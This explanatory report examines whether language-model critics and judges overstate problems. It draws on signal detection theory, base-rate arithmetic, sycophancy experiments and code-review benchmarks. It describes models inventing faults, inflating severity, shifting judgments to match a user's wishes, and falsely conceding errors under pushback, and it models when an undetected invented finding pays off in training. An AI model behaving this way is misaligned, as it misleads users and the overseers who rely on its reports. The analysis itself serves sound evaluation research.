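# Do language-model critics overstate the severity of problems?

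## What it means for a critic to overstate a problem

Language models now do much of the checking that people used to do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review as jobs in which one model checks another's output. Academic conferences have also begun to automate checks. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes how ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications before review, and reported a significant rate of wrong flags.

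An evaluator is a model that assesses work. It is a judge when it gives a score or verdict, a critic when it describes problems, and a verifier when it checks correctness, and many systems do more than one of these. Each problem an evaluator reports is a finding. People who complain that evaluators exaggerate may mean any of four things, each of which needs its own measurement: that a finding is false, that it is true but minor, that the review is full of trivial findings, or that the wording is shrill.

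### Four errors in one comment

Imagine a small script that puts the week's average temperature on an office noticeboard. It contains a Python function, `mean_temp(readings)`, whose only line returns `sum(readings) / len(readings)`. If the sensor sends no data, the list is empty, the division by zero stops the script with an error message, and someone restarts it. A careful reviewer would mention this as a minor point. Suppose that a critic writes the following instead:

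> This function modifies the caller's list. Critical: an empty list causes a division by zero. Rename `readings` to `temperature_readings`, add a blank line before the return, and use double quotes throughout the file. Minor: the missing docstring is an alarming failure that will leave future maintainers helpless.

The claim about the caller's list is false, because `sum` only reads it. The division by zero is real, but "critical" is too high a rating for a noticeboard. The same line might be critical in a program that controls a vaccine refrigerator. Severity is how much harm a problem does if nobody fixes it, judged against a stated purpose, and severity inflation is rating a problem higher than its consequences warrant. The remarks on naming, spacing and quotation marks are trivia, which are harmless individually but tiresome in large numbers. The critic correctly rates the missing docstring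 (a short description of what a function does) as minor, but then describes its absence as a catastrophe. This is an error of emphasis, which is the force of the wording as distinct from the severity.

Real reviews contain the same errors. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) reproduces a comment that warned of a possible memory leak in a line of C++. The line used placement new, which builds an object in memory the program already holds and allocates nothing, so there was nothing to leak. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code. Some models added requirements the task never stated or claimed there would be runtime errors without evidence. Others focused on extreme inputs or treated speed as a condition of acceptance. These errors can overlap. When a model objects to code for being slow, the code may really be slow, and the mistake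 is rejecting it for that reason.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model called CriticGPT at OpenAI and noted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that it occasionally overstates the severity of issues. In one of their samples, the task was to open files only if they were inside a safe directory. CriticGPT found a real hole in the path check, but it also warned that opening the file in read mode could "create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", though this was at most a missing feature. Human raters assessed the critiques on a form that asked separately whether each contained a nitpick and whether it contained a fake problem, but not whether it described a real problem as worse than it was.

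Studies of severity need a scale, and the labels that deployed tools give their comments do not always form one. *CR-Bench* (2026) defines severity as the extent of a bug's impact on the system and grades it low, medium or high, separately from the bug's root cause and the kind of effect it has. CodeRabbit, a commercial code reviewer, labels its comments "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick". *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) uses these labels as data but does not treat them as an ordered scale, which is sensible because a suspected bug can matter less than a badly needed restructuring.

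A reviewer's attention to trivia can show in how its comments are divided among topics. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), 44.4% of actionable human comments concerned correctness and reliability, and only 3.6% concerned code design. Design accounted for 16.2% of the AI comments, but only 3.3% of the AI comments that developers accepted and acted on. The extra design comments look like clutter, though developers may also ignore a sound remark about design because acting on it takes a lot of work.

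Even specialists find it hard to separate these categories. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts labelled 60 review comments as a bug hit, a valid suggestion or noise, and any two of them agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the same comments, and when it disagreed with the human majority, it mostly labelled bug hits as suggestions, so a model can also understate problems. Developers seem to notice this. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most frequent problem with AI review was incompleteness. At least half the time, 54% said, its comments failed to catch all the important issues, and 53% said they were too wordy or complex equally often. About a quarter had told the tool to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments, which can correct the emphasis but should not change the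 ratings.

Over-escalation is a separate error because it concerns action: a person or system responds more strongly than the problem warrants. If a team's software refuses to merge any change with an open comment, a correct remark about a docstring blocks the release even when the critic has rightly rated it as minor. Conversely, a critic sometimes calls a problem critical and nobody acts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) directly studies the decision to act and counts unwarranted action as the false alarm. In practice, overstated severity and over-escalation often occur together. Chen and colleagues point out that an evaluator that wrongly rejects sound work sends it back to the people whose time the system was meant to save.

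### Counting false alarms and misses

Researchers can count an evaluator's mistakes once they know which items are sound and which are defective. A false alarm is a sound item that the evaluator flags or rejects, and a miss is a defective item that it passes. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of defective items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective.

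Papers use different names for the error of reporting a problem where there is none. Kim and colleagues call a wrongly flagged citation a false positive, because "positive" in their study means invented. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* calls the rejection of correct code a false negative, because "positive" there means correct. A reader who compares the two without checking the definitions can mistake one kind of error for its opposite.

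Whether a judge is too harsh overall depends on the share of correct answers it is given as well as on its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If half the answers in a batch are correct, this judge passes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them, which is too generous. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%, which is too strict. The two kinds of error cancel out when 75% are correct. A study that uses mostly good work and a study that uses mostly bad work can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, even if its error rates are the same in both.

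Another difficulty with counting single findings is that a critic scored only on recall can do better by complaining about everything. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques also contained more nitpicks and invented problems.

### The ability to tell good from bad, and the threshold for complaining

An evaluator that flags more items may be better at detecting defects, or it may just need less evidence to flag an item. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each item produces some apparent evidence of a defect. Defective items produce more on average, but some sound items produce more than some defective ones. The evaluator flags any item whose evidence exceeds its threshold, which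 psychologists call the criterion.

Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In words, d′ ("d-prime") is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate. It gives the distance between the average sound item and the average defective one as the evaluator sees them, and a d′ of zero means that the evaluator cannot tell them apart. To get c, average the two z-scores and reverse the sign. It gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. A negative c means that the evaluator complains readily, a positive c that it needs a lot of evidence. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the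 reading.)

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people on a memory test, and the same arithmetic applies to two code reviewers. One flags 84% of the defective items and 16% of the sound ones. The other flags 98% of the defective items and 50% of the sound ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they distinguish defective items from sound ones about equally well. They differ in their threshold for flagging an item, c, which is 0 for the first reviewer and about −1 for the second. With equal numbers of each kind of item, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so the second looks less able because of its lower threshold. Wixted adds that instructions and incentives can move a threshold, which is why the distinction between ability and threshold matters for critics that work from a prompt.

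Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same spread. For language models, d′ seems to be roughly independent of the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports 72 comparisons in which a change meant to move the threshold should have left d′ the same. d′ changed detectably in 28 of them, by modest amounts and in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was saturated, the threshold moved every time and d′ moved three times. The threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers, rewording the prompt moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

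An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows evaluators' thresholds moving. They gave five models restaurant recommendations to audit, some correct and some breaking one of the user's criteria. They varied how elaborately the recommender claimed to have checked its work, and kept the recommendations and customer reviews the same. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the pooled false-alarm rate rose from 39% when the recommender gave no account of its checking to 60% when it gave a detailed one, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The models caught about 99% or more of the errors throughout, and d′ did not fall. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which on its own would suggest that the models had become worse at the task. Hit rates this close to 100% make any estimate of d′ rough, but the rise in false alarms does not depend on that estimate. The size of the rise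 varied between models. Qwen3-next-80b went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96% under the most elaborate account, while two Claude Opus models moved by 8 and 11 points.

Whether a low threshold is a fault depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. In this experiment, Chen and colleagues estimated that the extra suspicion was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

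### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a critic checks 1,000 items, 10 of which are bad. It catches 9 of the bad items and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of the critic's roughly 59 flags are right, a precision of about 15%, because the base rate, the share of bad items in the pile, is low. If 500 of the 1,000 items were bad, the same critic would be right in about 95% of its flags. Its d′ is about 2.9, better than either of Wixted's reviewers, and its c is about +0.2, which means it is somewhat reluctant to flag. Someone who reads its flags all day will still conclude that it flags too readily.

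Bayes' theorem gives the general rule: precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + share of sound items × false-alarm rate). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this rule to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. It assumes a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would respond to the alarms at that point.

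Citation checking comes close to the hypothetical example. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of valid references and caught just under half of the invented ones. If 2% of references are invented, which they consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the invented references but also flagged 70% of the valid ones, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct. Most of the flags from either checker would be wrong, but only DeepSeek-V3.2 flags most valid references.

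### Behaviour and motive

Inflating severity is a behaviour, so researchers can test for it by checking whether a critic's severity ratings are higher than those established independently, either from expert ratings or from the defects' later effects. The comparison needs care because a rater can consistently score work low, which measurement researchers call harshness, without misjudging any particular defect.

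"This critic inflates severity to appear thorough" is also a causal claim, so it requires evidence that the audience or the reward produces the inflation. For a language model, it is enough that the ratings depend on who will read them or on what training rewarded, even if the model has no wish to impress. Sycophancy, fitting an answer to what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy, is one form this dependence could take.

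Psychologists face a similar problem with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them report more things that never happened, as Stanislaw and Todorov note. Their memory may have improved, or they may have sensed what the experimenter hoped for and begun to report memories they were unsure of. Measuring d′ and the threshold separately shows which of the two changed, but not why a threshold moved. Evaluators' thresholds can move for mundane reasons, so these shifts need to be interpreted with caution. In the restaurant audits, the model explained about 60% of its wrong rejections of unlabelled evidence by saying it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Once Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, that explanation disappeared and false alarms fell sharply, although the audience and reward had not changed. Kim and colleagues saw false alarms more than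 triple when they let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up references in databases. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, but real papers are often missing from one database or another.

A test of motive has to keep the work the same and vary the audience or the reward. For example, a user could ask a critic for a quick look at the temperature script, then for a ruthless review. More findings the second time would prove little, because the user asked for a lower threshold. But an empty list can do the same harm to a noticeboard in both cases, so if the critic's rating of that harm rises from minor to critical, the request has caused the inflation.

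## Why a critic might exaggerate: sycophancy and rival explanations

A user who asks for a ruthless review shows that they expect to hear about serious faults. If the work has none, an accurate review is short, and the user may read "I found nothing worth changing" as a refusal to try. One hypothesis is that language models have learned to avoid disappointing users in this way, a form of sycophancy that leads them to criticize work on request whether or not it deserves criticism.

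In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026) draws the hypothesis from a lawyer's experience. Guttenbeil gives chatbots carefully constructed documents and asks them to attack the arguments. The replies almost always list weaknesses that the document already addresses, some of which they also list as strengths. When challenged, the chatbot replies that it did not really engage with the text. Guttenbeil offers two reasons. First, benchmarks that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer reward guessing, and for a model trained to do well on them, reporting no flaw may be like leaving an answer blank. Second, training on human approval then favours whatever looks thorough. Guttenbeil also suspects the instructions that companies build into their chat products, because the problem is worst in the first few replies.

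These observations come from one user, who wrote the documents and also decided which criticisms of them were unfounded. Guttenbeil did not count the criticisms or compare differently worded requests. The article's claims are best treated as hypotheses to test.

### Feedback that follows the user's opinion

An older experiment found that language models can adjust their criticism to suit the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on three kinds of text: solutions to mathematics problems, 300 arguments that GPT-3.5 had written with deliberate logical errors, and 400 short poems by language models. Each assistant commented on a text without knowing the user's opinion of it, then commented again after the user added one of four remarks: that they really liked it, had written it, really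 disliked it, or had not written it. GPT-4 picked the more positive of the two comments. The researchers measured sycophancy by how much more often GPT-4 picked the second comment after favourable remarks than after unfavourable ones. If the user's opinion had no effect, GPT-4 would pick the second comment about half the time whatever the remark, and the difference would be near zero.

In both mathematics and poetry, comments became more positive when the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. So a sycophantic critic may well tell users that something is bad if that is what they hope to hear. The measure is less helpful on severity because it records how often comments became more negative, not by how much. It also doesn't distinguish between a blunter statement of the same faults and an invented fault.

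In at least one of the published examples, Claude 2 invented a fault. The argument was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight is a mixture of all the visible colours, some of which the atmosphere scatters before they reach the ground. When the user said they really liked the argument, Claude 2 called the premise accurate and the reasoning valid. When the user said they really disliked it, Claude 2 wrote that the argument rested on a flawed premise, because sunlight does not contain a true mix of all visible wavelengths. Sunlight does contain them all, though in unequal amounts.

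Disliking an argument is different from asking for tough criticism of one's own work, and those assistants are several generations old. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the case Guttenbeil describes. Many assistants now keep notes about a user from one session to the next. The experiment's scripted users told an assistant about a setback caused by feedback that had let errors through, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking. They were frustrated that they had been reassured instead of corrected. The assistant could write a note about this. In a new session, with any such note loaded, the same model judged unrelated work.

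Without notes, none of the five Claude models in the test claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of 40 sound arguments. With notes, Sonnet 5 did so for 64.5% of them, Opus 4.7 for 60.5%, Fable 5 for 53.9% and Opus 4.8 for 45.8%. The models also marked down good proofs from mathematical olympiads, but by much less. On a four-grade scale from incorrect to correct, the largest average drop on strong proofs was about a fifth of a grade. Arguments in prose may leave more room for objections than proofs do, but the two tests also differ in method. A model judged whether the comments on arguments asserted flaws, while the proof grades were compared directly with reference grades.

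Other scripted users had described a painful event and asked for kindness. Notes from those conversations made the models more lenient instead. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions with such notes and 22.0% without them.

Because the work and the task stayed the same, the change must have come from what the model had recorded about the user. This is the best evidence so far that a user's wish for criticism can make a model invent problems. It is less clear that the cause was sycophancy. About 92% of the notes from users who wanted rigour contained an explicit rule for evaluating their work, so the models may have been applying an instruction too zealously. In the main tests, Liang and colleagues also paired the notes about rigour with sound work and the notes about kindness with flawed work, so the results show the direction of the errors but not whether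 the stricter models also caught more real flaws. The results also count the flaws the models asserted without measuring how serious the models said those flaws were.

When no note hinted at what the user wanted, these models rarely found fault with a sound argument. That does not fit a general tendency to invent problems, but the result may not apply to Guttenbeil's requests, which were openly adversarial, or to longer documents, which offer more places to look for a fault.

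### One name for several behaviours

In ancient Athens a *sykophantēs* was a false accuser, and the word came to mean a flatterer only much later. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) mentions this history in a footnote and presents a benchmark whose rules cover both senses. The benchmark simulates conversations in which a user keeps pressing for a particular answer, and a model judge scores the assistant's replies. One rule requires praise, criticism and blame to match the available grounds. Another requires the same of any action the assistant recommends or helps with.

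Pulipaka and colleagues illustrate the rules with a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately and asks for a draft complaint. An assistant that calls the colleague malicious breaks the first rule, since a missed deadline does not establish malice. An assistant that drafts a demand for dismissal breaks the second, even if it admits in the same reply that the intent is unproven. In this report's terms, the first assistant overstates a problem and the second over-escalates. The benchmark counts both as sycophancy because the user's wishes, not the evidence, would explain the harshness.

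The benchmark scores warmth separately, which helps to distinguish emphasis from substance, since a reply can be cold and still accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the eight models they tested either gave way under sustained pressure or, when told to put accuracy first, tended to become cold and dismissive. A developer who tries to reduce flattery with a stern instruction may get a model that is unpleasant but no more exact about what is wrong.

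These behaviours are also distinct inside the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three of them. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5 although it can do the sum. It shows genuine agreement if it agrees with a correct claim, and sycophantic praise if it adds "You are brilliant", however it answers the sum. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then added some of that direction to the model's activity as it ran, a technique called steering. In the Qwen3-30B model, strengthening sycophantic agreement left praise and genuine agreement almost unchanged, and the other two behaviours could also be changed separately.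 Two smaller models showed a similar pattern, with somewhat clearer separation for some behaviours than others.

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied agreement and praise, not harsh feedback, which may or may not have its own direction in a model's activations. If it does, training that removes flattery could leave harshness unchanged. Either way, a low score on a flattery test is weak evidence about how readily a model invents faults.

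### Where the tendency comes from

Guttenbeil puts much of the blame on training that rewards human approval. Sharma and colleagues found evidence for part of this account. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, had GPT-4 label how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs and biases was one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also preferred truthful replies. Claude 2's feedback became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from reward, though some sycophancy was already present when that stage began.

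*Don't Blame The Preferences*, a later study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), suggests that most sycophancy may arise before the stage of training called preference alignment. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of instructions and good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then learns which of two replies people or other models prefer (preference alignment). Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released copies from each stage. Before any fine-tuning, all three models agreed with opinions the user had just expressed about 72% of the time. Across three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92% as high as their scores after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

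The three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a correct answer, whether it echoes opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image. None measures harsh feedback. The largest of the models has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system. Still, the study weakens any argument that infers why critics exaggerate solely from the fact that people reward pleasing answers. A model could instead learn to exaggerate criticism from its training examples. If nearly every review in the fine-tuning data lists weaknesses, the model will learn to list them too, even if no human rater ever preferred a longer list.

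### What a critic's confession is worth

The chatbots in Guttenbeil's story admitted inventing their criticisms. This is weak evidence that they did, because models also admit to mistakes they have not made. When Sharma and colleagues responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The five assistants they tested changed between 32% and 86% of their answers, and were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

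*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) took a published benchmark of user pushback and varied only whether the user named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the rate at which models adopted the user's position by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. A user who tells a critic that it has recycled a strength as a weakness has named the alternative answer, so a critic that then admits to this may be doing little more than repeating the accusation.

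Yet pushback can also bring out the truth. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often small open models abandoned right answers to multiple-choice questions and how often they repaired wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (word fragments) before giving its final answer, a challenge lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens it repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee gives a simple formula for the net change:

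Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. A challenge raises accuracy when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%.

If a critic behaved the same way, challenging its findings would improve the list if fewer than about three quarters of them were right, and make it worse if more were. Lee used exam questions, so that figure shouldn't be relied on for critiques, but the same reasoning applies. Guttenbeil reports that the criticism becomes useful after three to five rounds of pushback. This is plausible if most of the early findings were false, but an author would have the same experience if the critic had dropped its sound objections along with the bad ones.

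A model may apologize without changing its answer. In the same experiments, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

Longer reasoning does not guarantee honesty either. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave models a hint about which answer the user favoured, and compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually made the models less likely to follow the hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on factual questions. Of those it would otherwise have answered correctly, it followed the hint on 17% with reasoning and 8% without. Models followed the hint more often on subjective questions, and when reasoning made them more likely to do so, it tended to argue one side and leave out the trade-offs. Reviewing is largely subjective, so a critic may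 argue well for a fault that it would not have found if the user had hoped for praise.

### When an invented finding pays

The claim that a critic gains by looking thorough can be made precise. Suppose that a critic adds an invented finding to a review. With probability p the reader catches it and the critic loses l. Otherwise the critic gains g, the credit for having found something. The invention pays on average when

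(1 − p)g > pl

which is the same as p < g/(g + l). If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, inventing a finding pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 0.25. At p = 0.2 the critic expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. At p = 0.3 it expects to lose 0.2. None of this requires a model to make the calculation or to care about the result. The gains and losses can be rewards in training, which makes behaviour that pays on average more common.

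The inequality gives a review with no findings a value of zero. Guttenbeil argues that it may be worth less, because it looks like a failure to answer. If readers mark an empty review down by e, an invented finding has a higher expected value than an empty review when p < (g + e)/(g + l). With e = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit on p doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Guttenbeil advises users to tell the model that finding no genuine weakness is an acceptable answer, and even a preferred one. In the inequality, that advice works by lowering e. Benchmarks that score a wrong answer the same as a blank one set l and e to zero, so a guess has a higher expected score than a blank unless it is certain to be wrong.

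The chance of being caught, p, depends on the kind of error. A reader can look up a fabricated court case in minutes, as Guttenbeil notes, but only someone who knows the subject or reads the whole document closely can recognise a fabricated weakness. Inflated severity is probably harder still to catch, because a reader who confirms that the problem exists may not check how serious it is. If graders check only whether each problem is real when they rate critiques during training, they raise p for inventions but hardly change it for exaggerations. CriticGPT's rating form had this gap.

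Some training schemes have rewarded critics for inventing issues. But we can't conclude from the inequality alone that a given critic exaggerates for this reason. The value of p depends on who gives the rewards, and a model trained by careless graders may keep inventing findings even for an expert who will catch every one.

### People who criticise to look clever

Human critics face a similar temptation, and there is evidence that being negative can benefit them. According to an account quoted by The Dish (2014), in the early 1980s the psychologist Teresa Amabile took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same reviewer, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each into a positive and a negative version. She showed them to 55 students, who thought the negative author was more intelligent and competent, but also less warm and more cruel.

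Amabile published this work in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel". According to the abstract, reprinted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges had rated the positive review as better and more forceful. A critic whose reward depends on seeming expert therefore has a lot to gain from being negative, with very little work.

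Amabile's experiments measured how an audience sees a harsh critic, not whether people become harsh in order to impress. Other research bears on the second question. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had a higher status than they did. In experiments by Gibson and Poposki, reported by the British Psychological Society, some students had a conversation while trying to come across as smart, happy, confident, introverted or extraverted. Afterwards they tended to rate their partner lower on the trait they had tried to display, but not on other traits.

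Gibson and Poposki think the students judged their partners more harshly because trying to appear smart makes people compare themselves with others and see themselves as smarter, so the other person seems less smart. If they are right, an audience can make someone a harsher judge without that person deciding to exaggerate. However, the students were rating people, not pieces of work, so applying this explanation to book reviews or code reviews is a guess.

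Whether harshness makes a critic more credible may depend on what the audience expects. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found that consumers regard people who leave negative product reviews as less credible than people who leave positive ones. Kim and Goodman attribute this to a norm, since most product reviews are positive and readers expect them to be. The negative reviewers were also less persuasive. But a user who has just asked for a ruthless review expects faults, so a favourable review breaks the norm.

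The human studies suggest two ways a language model could learn to exaggerate. Raters may reward harshness because they mistake it for expertise, or models may copy the habits of reviewers who wanted to look clever. A critic could also exaggerate for reasons unrelated to an audience.

### Duller explanations

A critic that does not know a field's norms may object to ordinary practice, such as an ethnographer's having no control group. It would make the same objection whether it was talking to the author's friend or enemy. A critic that has missed part of a long document may complain that the author ignores a problem which the author solves twenty pages later. Missing part of the text would explain Guttenbeil's first complaint, about weaknesses that the text has already addressed, at least as well as sycophancy would. It would explain the second complaint less well, because a critic that has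 just praised how a document handles an objection has presumably seen the passage.

Severity ratings can be wrong even if every finding is true. If a prompt asks for "critical", "major" and "minor" problems without defining them, the critic has to guess the boundaries between them. It may rank the problems correctly but label them all one level too high. The critic may also list weaknesses simply to fill in a format. When asked for strengths and weaknesses, a critic that has learned to supply some of each may list four weaknesses whether the paper is brilliant or terrible.

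Deliberate caution is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from a tendency to report problems to look thorough, because both produce doubtful findings. Suppose a critic assigns probability q to a suspected defect being real. If a miss does harm m and a false alarm does harm f, the critic should report the defect when qm > (1 − q)f, or q > f/(f + m). If a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the critic should report anything with more than a 25% chance of being real. Most findings near that threshold will be false, even though reporting them was correct.

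The limit is the same as in the example of the invented finding, but it applies to a different probability. A cautious critic responds to the chance that a finding is true, while a critic that gains from looking thorough responds to the chance that someone will notice it is false. An experimenter can distinguish the two by announcing that an expert will check every finding and discard the bad ones. False alarms then do less harm, so the cautious critic should report at least as many doubtful findings as before. The other critic should report fewer, because it gains only from inventions that go undetected.

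The table gives a comparable test for each explanation. In every case the work under review stays the same.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | The user's stated opinion of the work | Findings and severity ratings follow the opinion, up or down |
| Looking thorough | Whether an expert will check each finding | Doubtful findings become rarer when the expert checks |
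| Ignorance of the field's norms | Whether the prompt explains those norms | Objections to normal practice disappear and others remain |
| Incomplete reading | How far the answer to an objection is from the passage it concerns | The objection disappears when the two are side by side |
| Caution about misses | The stated cost of a miss | The number of findings changes, but each keeps its severity rating |
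| Vague severity scale | Whether each level has a definition and examples | Ratings change, but the list of findings does not |
| Filling in a format | Whether the requested format has a section for weaknesses | Without the section, the number of findings begins to depend on the quality of the work |

Several rows may apply to a real critic at once, and a single experiment can fit more than one. The users in Liang and colleagues' study who wanted rigour had failed an exam or suffered some other setback because someone missed their errors. In effect, they had told the model that missing errors was harmful, so a cautious critic would also have lowered its threshold. In another part of the study, the models chose between two poems, and the user had supposedly written the one that the benchmark rates as stronger. Opus 4.7 preferred the user's poem 55% of the time without notes and 24% of the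 time with notes about rigour. Caution explains this drop less well, because a critic afraid of missing faults has reason to look harder at both poems but little reason to turn against the user's.

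## Tests on work known to be sound or defective

It is hard to establish why a critic reports a problem that does not exist, but easier to count how often it does so if someone has already worked out which items are sound. Researchers therefore count an evaluator's false alarms by giving it clean controls, which are pieces of work known to be sound. Short programs make good clean controls because anyone can run them and check the results.

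### Correct programs that models reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen assembled over 700 programming tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Every task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the task description and one of the programs, and decided without running it whether it did what the description required. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

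None of these prompts asked for harsh criticism, and the longest told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. Yet when GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 43 of HumanEval's 164 correct programs and accepted four of the 164 buggy ones. With the longest prompt, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no buggy ones. On MBPP, the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 36% to 88%.

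The table gives the HumanEval results for all five models. The figure before each arrow is for the yes-or-no prompt, and the figure after it is for the longest prompt.

| Model | False alarms (of 164) | Misses (of 164) | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 → 120 | 4 → 0 | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43 → 59 | 4 → 1 | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42 → 56 | 14 → 9 | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
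| Mistral Small 3.1 | 59 → 80 | 11 → 8 | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 → 138 | 28 → 10 | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |

As before, d′ measures ability and c measures the threshold for rejecting a program. Neither has a finite value when a model misses nothing, so the calculation applies a common correction, adding 0.5 to each count of hits and false alarms and 1 to each total. GPT-4o's hit rate with the longest prompt becomes 164.5/165 instead of 164/164.

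All five thresholds fell, and GPT-4o's fell furthest. No model became clearly better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. The changes in d′ for the two strongest models are too uncertain to interpret because they depend on a few misses. If GPT-4o had passed one buggy program with the longest prompt instead of none, its d′ would have been 1.75, and its threshold would still have dropped to −1.49. Claude's apparent rise in d′, from 2.55 to 2.72, disappeared when Jin and Chen ran the same prompt again for another experiment. Claude then rejected 46.0% of the correct programs instead of 36.0% and missed 1.9% of the buggy ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and again a threshold of about −1.0.

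Lowering the threshold gave GPT-4o four fewer misses but 77 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. Claude had three fewer misses and 16 more false alarms, or about five for each miss avoided. These ratios assume equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. If bugs are rarer, each avoided miss comes with more false alarms.

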